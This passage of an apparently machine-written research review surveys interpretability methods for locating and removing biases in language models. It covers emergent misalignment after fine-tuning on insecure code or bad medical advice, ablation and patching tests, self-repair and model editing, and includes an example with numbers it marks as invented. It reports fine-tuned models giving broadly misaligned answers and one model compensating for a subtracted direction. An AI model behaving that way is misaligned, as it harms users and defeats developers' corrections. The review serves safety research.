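| Cosine with toxic features: insecure code | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.139 | 0.303 | 0.168 |
| Misaligned answers: secure code | 56 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Misaligned answers: insecure code | 97 | 63 | 6 | 35 | 81 |

Insecure code was closer to the toxic features than secure code was in every model, and wrong health, career and legal advice showed the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Among the three Gemma models, higher cosine similarity to these features also went with more misalignment. But Llama had the highest cosine and gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Secure code also caused 56 misaligned answers in Gemma-2-2B despite a cosine of only 0.047, so spillover from nearby toxic features can't be the only cause.

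It is also unclear what the "insecure" features represent. Automatic labels describe some as responding to user permissions, file paths or scientific measurements, none of which is harmful in itself. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that people often discuss insecure coding in hostile language online, which would bring the two kinds of feature together, but they did not test this.

Their most practical result comes from filtering data. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half whose features were most similar to toxic ones, and trained Gemma-2-2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a 34.5% reduction. Removing a random half left 84, and removing examples that a language model classified as harmful left 59.

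If the counts are comparable with those in the table, the filter removed nearly all of the misalignment that the insecure examples added, since secure code alone led to 56 misaligned answers. Still, the language-model judge did almost as well without using the geometry. The result shows that closeness to toxic features identifies harmful training examples, but the examples could be harmful for some other reason correlated with closeness. The researchers call their evidence mainly correlational, and say that a causal test would change the distance between features and check whether misalignment changes too.

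### Why training settles on the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues compare broad misalignment with the alternative that developers might have expected, a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. They produced such a model by adding a KL-divergence penalty, which discourages changes in the model's output probabilities. But the broad solution had a lower training loss and withstood small perturbations better. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training. Training therefore tends to reach the broad solution unless something discourages it.

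Wang and colleagues explain the toxic persona similarly. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of whom would give bad advice. Strengthening one of these characters makes the bad training answers more probable, which lowers the loss, but the model also takes on the rest of that character's behaviour. In this explanation, unlike in spillover, training strengthens the toxic feature because doing so helps with the task.

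In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that would avoid the broad solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss. This fits the claim that the broad solution is easier to reach, but the schedules may have been too similar to produce a different one.

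Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to predict which prompts would lead to misbehaviour after fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the average training prompt led to more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how predictable individual prompts are, because Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the layer that worked best. Without grouping, Zhang and colleagues could explain 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from activations before fine-tuning.

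Li and colleagues regard the distance effect as evidence against the persona explanation, because models merely told to act evil showed no such trend on average. But the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. Fine-tuning could also produce the distance effect by strengthening a persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Their result does rule out a persona that takes over equally on every prompt.

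Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of training methods is harder for the spillover explanation to account for. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Both runs began with the same features in the same arrangement, so overlap between features alone cannot explain the difference.

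Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on an existing tendency towards misalignment. Consistent with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest adapters to 1.3% with the largest. But the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed no such peak with small adapters, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still led to about 22% misaligned answers. They propose that bad medical advice is close enough to general misalignment that training on it produces general misalignment even with plenty of capacity.

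An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt comes closest to testing whether training favours the misalignment direction or strengthens it only by accident. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting that direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, whereas subtracting random directions left it at or below its usual level. They infer that the model learned to compensate for the subtraction by strengthening the direction further.

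Spillover between features could explain some compensation, but probably not a doubling of misalignment. If a toxic direction and a neighbouring medical feature have a cosine of 0.4, subtracting 2 along the toxic direction reduces the medical feature by 0.8. If training restored only the medical feature, spillover would add back $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ of the 2 subtracted from the toxic one. The doubling fits better with a loss that rewards the toxic direction itself, although later layers may not turn activation strength into behaviour so simply.

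In BLOCK-EM, by contrast, holding misalignment features back during training worked, probably because the model could not compensate in the same way. A model can learn to offset a fixed subtraction, and the offset remains if the subtraction stops after training. BLOCK-EM penalises the strength a feature reaches, so strengthening a restrained feature only increases the penalty. The model has to find other features instead, as it eventually did in the longer runs.

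## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Researchers have reduced emergent misalignment in different models by restraining 20 SAE features, removing one direction or restoring five attention heads. These results can all be true, and they don't show which explanation is best because each team mainly tested its own kind of unit. A fair comparison would apply the same tests to every kind of unit in one model, including tests where the explanations predict different outcomes.

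### What each explanation predicts

The most informative test is a removal curve. Researchers rank the units on one set of examples, remove more and more of them, and measure how much of the bias remains on new examples. Suppose $n$ units make additive contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to the bias, scaled so that they sum to 1. Removing a set $S$ leaves

$$R(S) = 1 - \sum_{i \in S} c_i .$$

If $S$ is a random set of $k$ units, the average of $R(S)$ is $1 - k/n$, however unequal the contributions are, so the random control is a straight line. The gap between this line and the curve for the chosen units shows how concentrated the bias is. Real networks are not additive, so researchers have to measure the random curve too. If that curve falls much faster than $1 - k/n$, the removals are probably damaging the model in general.

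If the output is linear in an $n$-dimensional activation, removing $k$ random perpendicular directions removes $k/n$ of the bias on average. With 4,096 dimensions, one random direction removes about 0.02%, so beating a random direction is an easy test. Beating a direction for a different concept, which the judge-model study also tried, is a harder test.

| Test | A few neurons or features | A direction or subspace | A small circuit |
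|---|---|---|---|
| Removing more units | Most of the bias goes with the first few units | The bias falls slowly as neurons go, but sharply with the first few directions | Cutting a few edges removes the bias, and keeping only those edges preserves it |
| Random set of equal size | Has little effect | Random directions have little effect, but random neurons do nearly as well as chosen ones | Has little effect |
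| New prompts | The same units matter | The same subspace matters | The same circuit still produces the bias, even if a new search lists other edges |
| Retraining the SAE | The same features reappear | Features may change, but they span the same subspace | No prediction, unless the circuit consists of features |
| Changing the unit | The bias stays compact only in units close to the original ones | The bias looks spread out in neurons and compact in rotated axes | The edges stay few, whether the vectors they carry involve few neurons or many |
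| Other abilities | Suffer if the units have other jobs | Suffer if useful signals overlap with the subspace | Suffer if other tasks use the same edges |

Retraining the language model, unlike retraining the SAE, tests whether training tends to produce the same mechanism. If the retrained model has the same bias but a different mechanism, the explanation of the first model can still be correct.

More than one explanation can also pass the tests for the same bias. If the direction behind a bias lies almost entirely along three neurons, removing either the direction or the neurons will remove the bias. Naming the three neurons is then more informative, because most directions can't be described with so few.

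### Six levels of claim

Studies disagree partly because their claims differ in strength. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels. The right-hand column applies them to a reward model with a length bias.

| Level | What researchers claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry information about the feature | Some decoder estimates length better than a guess that ignores the activations |
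| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature accurately | A linear probe predicts length with a small error |
| 3. Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction | The direction stands for length, not a mixture of length and topic |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with a reconstruction in place of the activations | Rewards barely change when an SAE's output replaces the activations |
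| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Without the direction, padding no longer raises the reward |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | The account predicts the reward for a new kind of padding and the response of later layers |

The type of decoder matters at the second level. For example, a model might store two independent binary features, each active 10% of the time, in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Replacing negative values of $h$ with zero recovers $f_1$ exactly unless both features are active, which gives an $R^2$ of $1 - 0.1/0.9$, or about 0.89. The best linear decoder reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about a bias.

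Shi and colleagues do not assume that reaching one level implies reaching those below it. A decoder can recover a feature's value without finding the direction that the model uses, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour while computing it differently. Features that have learned little can also score highly. The survey cites Korznikov and colleagues, who kept SAE directions close to their random starting values and still got scores near those of fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. An SAE with nearly random directions is therefore a useful control for claims about features, alongside random features from a trained SAE.

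D'Souza's stereotype classifier reached the second level. It detected stereotypes from the activations, but removing the coordinates it relied on hardly changed the model's preferences. Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from DeBERTa, and the reward stopped rising with length on a benchmark they had not used to find the direction, which supports a fifth-level claim. A sixth-level claim would also need a prediction made in advance, such as how much the reward for a particular new answer should change.

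### Going back to the choice of unit

Results at these levels can show that the researchers started with the wrong unit. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reconsidering the unit after the tests and basing the explanation on whatever stayed the same when conditions changed. For the unstable SAE features in GPT-2, that would be the subspace they span. The explanation can also move from a subspace to neurons, so researchers who find a subspace should check whether a few neurons produce its whole effect.

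Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Zebra finches immediately stop singing when researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region, but they recover their song after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that can otherwise function without it. Ablating part of a language model is also sudden, so a large effect does not by itself show that the part computes the bias.

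### Whether circuit searches recover known mechanisms

Nobody knows the mechanism of most learned biases, so researchers test search methods on models whose mechanisms they know. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose creators specified the circuits in advance, and four tasks for which other researchers had traced circuits by hand in ordinary language models. They ran each search method 30 times per task and made every circuit it found the same size as the known one.

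The table gives the average percentage of new prompts on which the circuits gave the same answer as the whole model. For the task of comparing years, it gives the average percentage on which they gave a correct answer. The two InterpBench tasks are the ones on which edge attribution patching (EAP) did worst. The Edge-SP method learns which edges to keep.

| | Known circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
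|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Comparing years | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Completing acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
| InterpBench task 113 | 99.9 | 59.1 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| InterpBench task 97 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |

EAP-IG did well on all five tasks, which supports using it instead of plain EAP to study biases. But the percentages measure behaviour, not overlap with the known circuit built into the benchmark. Many different circuits can perform the same task, so a circuit that gives the right answers may not be the built-in one.

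Researchers also have to choose between candidate circuits. They usually prefer the one whose output probabilities are closest to the whole model's after they replace the activations on all other edges. In the four language-model tasks, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. Depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on this measure reproduced fewer answers on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The shortfall was typically only one or two percentage points when the replacement activations came from other prompts. With zeros as replacements, the better-scoring circuit reproduced fewer answers in 41.2% of pairs, and for Edge-SP the average shortfall rose to nearly 12 points.

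Some disagreement is unavoidable, because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares final answers. Geng and colleagues trace much of it to the replaced activations, which give the circuit inputs it would not receive in the intact model. For 100 wrong choices, they restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made the score favour the better circuit on both the search prompts and new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so it would help to know how often the same search could turn a right choice into a wrong one.

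These results favour replacing activations with ones from other prompts, rather than with zeros, when studying a bias, and checking every candidate circuit on new prompts. A bias score is graded, so small changes in a circuit's inputs could affect it even when they would leave a clear-cut answer unchanged.

### Patching a subspace can open a dormant pathway

A patch along a direction can change the output in exactly the expected way even though the model never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units and computes

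$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the activation for $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. The two activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along the direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patched activation is therefore $(3, 2, 1)$, which gives an output of $4 + 1 = 5$. The patch works by using the variation in a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one, although the result makes it seem that the network stores its input along this direction.

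This can happen in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, that layer has 3,072 values, which a matrix reduces to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which the model chooses between two names and an early signal determines which position later heads ignore. They trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream to transfer this signal between prompts. The table shows how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

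| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that cannot reach the output, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP did not help. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the residual-stream direction is real.

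Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check would also reject good explanations. Inputs cause variation along many dimensions, including some that later components ignore, so a correct direction can also have a disconnected part. Both papers treat the third unit's direction in the copying network as correct, but when Wu, Geiger and colleagues remove its disconnected part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

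Their calculation depends on leaving the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe a patch along the line this part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 again, but it is also 5 for the illusory direction, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same line. The copying network therefore cannot be used to test whether the check works in a real MLP, where hundreds of dimensions affect the output.

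The objection about the size of the effect is stronger. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they note that a large relative reduction can be trivial. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, about half of the preference has gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that halves the preference would matter. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The two teams therefore agree that the usable direction is in the residual stream, but disagree about what to call the weak one in the MLP.

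Biases usually appear as partial shifts in a score, so researchers have to use graded measures, which can make a dormant pathway look important. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others, because a direction fitted to a single pair may only copy that pair's answer. It also helps to check whether the whole component matters.

A mean difference is safer than a trained direction here. Adding it to an MLP's hidden layer without rescaling changes the MLP's output by exactly the average amount that real cues do, so it cannot activate a pathway that the cues leave inactive on average.

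### Backup components can hide an effect

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a seven-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, while some MLPs that had been suppressing that answer suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might otherwise have explained why the model could cope with missing parts.

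Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found compensation in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

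Some of the compensation requires no backup component. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the final activation by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is magnified:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

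Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may explain about 30% of the compensation.

A newer study questions whether "backup" is the right description. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict:

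$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

If a component only became active when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. In 68 of the 81 cases, the contribution instead followed a sloping line. In 52 of those 68 cases, $\gamma$ was negative, so the component opposed the main neurons even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. If the main neurons add 4 to the verdict and a counterweight subtracts 1, removing the main neurons also ends the subtraction, so the verdict falls by 3 instead of 4.

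The lines also predicted the results at two intermediate doses not used to fit them, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing between two names, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach also followed such lines, and all seven were counterweights. However, in the chat models the researchers studied only later units associated with words for truth and falsehood, and they fitted the lines only between the normal and the opposite signal. Other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

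The idea of a dose also shows why setting a neuron to zero can mislead. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 when an answer is padded and 2 when it is concise. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, removes the difference between them. Zero is twice as far below the midpoint as the concise value is, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of −2 for the padded answer and replaces the signal for padding with an exaggerated signal for conciseness. Researchers can therefore learn little about the neuron's normal role from a bias that reverses after such an ablation.

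Researchers can look for hidden redundancy by removing components together as well as separately. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which activity that prepared a movement recovered quickly after researchers silenced one side of a brain region, but not after they silenced both. Silencing one side alone would not have shown that either side could restore the other.

Compensation is only one reason Nadaf found a mismatch in reward models between components' direct contributions and the effects of patching them. For one pair of answers, the last MLP made the largest direct contribution to the Skywork reward (5.6 points), while patching the first MLP changed the reward most (30.3 points). That large effect doesn't mean the preference is located in the first MLP, because patching an early layer's output replaces much of the information about which words the answer contains. The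 two correlations reported earlier are also rough, since each averages over just three pairs of answers.

### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a language model is where the model stores it, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Separately, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to the weights of one MLP.

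If the assumption were right, edits would work best in the layers where restoring activations had helped most. In layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation between edit success and the effect of restoring activations was −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the localisation result raised this only to 94.8%.

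The average success score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer to explain. That weakens the test, but it also shows that the edits worked almost wherever they were made. Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. They found a clearer relationship between localisation and editing success only when they changed the editing task to resemble the localisation experiment, by training the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the localisation results did.

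Makelov and colleagues show that patching an MLP along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-1 edit of its weights, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Wang and Veitch later found that intervening on randomly chosen attention heads could change behaviour about as well as intervening on heads selected by a localisation method.

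A developer who wants to correct a bias should likewise compare several places to intervene, including ones that look unimportant in a localisation study.

### An invented bias, tested four ways

This example, with all numbers invented, shows how the tests work together. A reward model gives padded answers 2 points more than concise answers with the same content. Researchers rank units of four kinds on one set of problems and remove the chosen units on another. The units are 100,000 MLP neurons and 30,000 edges across the whole model, and 20,000 SAE features and 4,000 dimensions in the residual stream at one middle layer. "Accuracy" is how often the model, with the chosen units removed, prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one of equal length. The bias figures have a margin of error of 3 points.

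| Removed | Bias left: chosen units | Bias left: random units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 100 neurons | 96% | 100% | 80% |
| 1,000 neurons | 81% | 99% | 79% |
| 10,000 neurons | 38% | 90% | 70% |
| 5 features | 72% | 100% | 80% |
| 20 features | 31% | 100% | 79% |
| 80 features | 14% | 100% | 78% |
| 1 direction | 34% | 100% | 79% |
| 2 directions | 15% | 100% | 79% |
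| 5 directions | 13% | 100% | 76% |
| 30 edges | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 300 edges | 62% | 98% | 77% |
| 3,000 edges | 24% | 55% | 58% |

Removing the chosen neurons reduces the bias more than removing random ones, so the bias is not spread evenly across neurons. But removing a tenth of all neurons still leaves 38% of the bias and lowers accuracy by 10 points. These results rule out the claim that the 100 highest-ranked neurons account for the bias, though a better ranking might find a smaller set that does.

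Removing 20 of the SAE's 20,000 features reduces the bias by 69% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the bias is localised in this SAE. When the researchers train a second SAE, only nine of those 20 features reappear, but removing the second SAE's own top 20 still reduces the bias by 67%. The individual features are therefore a poor choice for the final explanation, though their labels may still help people to understand it.

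**Directions.** Removing the second direction reduces bias by another 19 points, well beyond the margin of error. Removing the next three reduces it by only 2 more points in total and lowers accuracy, so two directions are enough. Removing the 20 features as well leaves 14%, hardly less than removing the two directions alone, so the features and the directions mostly represent the same signal.

**Edges.** Cutting 300 edges removes a good part of the bias, but keeping only those edges does not reproduce it. The model then shows 18% of the bias, compared with 15% when the researchers keep no edges. At 3,000 edges, even random cuts remove nearly half of the bias and the model can barely judge answers, so the 24% in that row is not evidence of a circuit. The search has not found a small circuit, but one may still exist.

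The best-supported conclusion is that a plane in the residual stream carries about 85% of the bias. To reach the sixth level of claim, the researchers would predict the result of another experiment before running it. If the plane carries 1.7 of the 2 points, shifting the activations of concise answers within the plane by as much as padding normally does should raise their reward by about 1.7 points. A rise of 1.6 would support this account, while a rise of 0.3 would suggest that removing the plane had reduced the bias by disrupting something else. The researchers would also repeat the removal with other kinds of padding.

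### Choosing tests for a purpose

The researchers in this example might not need all of these tests. Barez and colleagues discuss monitoring, steering and editing as separate uses of interpretability, and each requires different evidence.

To detect a bias, a developer needs a signal that predicts biased outputs on new kinds of input with few false alarms. The signal doesn't have to cause the bias, so the first two levels of claim can be enough. But a signal that only accompanies the bias may stop working after further training, so the developer has to keep checking it against the model's behaviour. Fast methods are also useful for deciding where to look. With Nadaf's software, splitting up the reward for one pair of answers takes about 10 seconds, while patching all 64 attention and MLP blocks takes about 30 minutes.

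To correct a bias, a developer needs an intervention that reduces it on new prompts, works better than a random intervention of the same size and leaves other abilities intact. It matters less whether the intervention acts where the bias arises. The developer must also measure other biases afterwards and repeat the tests if training continues, because the misalignment that BLOCK-EM suppressed returned through other features in longer training runs.

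Explaining how a bias arose requires evidence from training, because the same direction in a finished model can have different causes. A length direction might reflect human raters' preference for long answers, or a correlation between length and quality in the training data. Researchers can compare saved versions of the model to see when the direction begins to affect the reward. They can also retrain the model on data in which long and short answers are equally good, or suppress the direction during training, and check whether the bias still develops.
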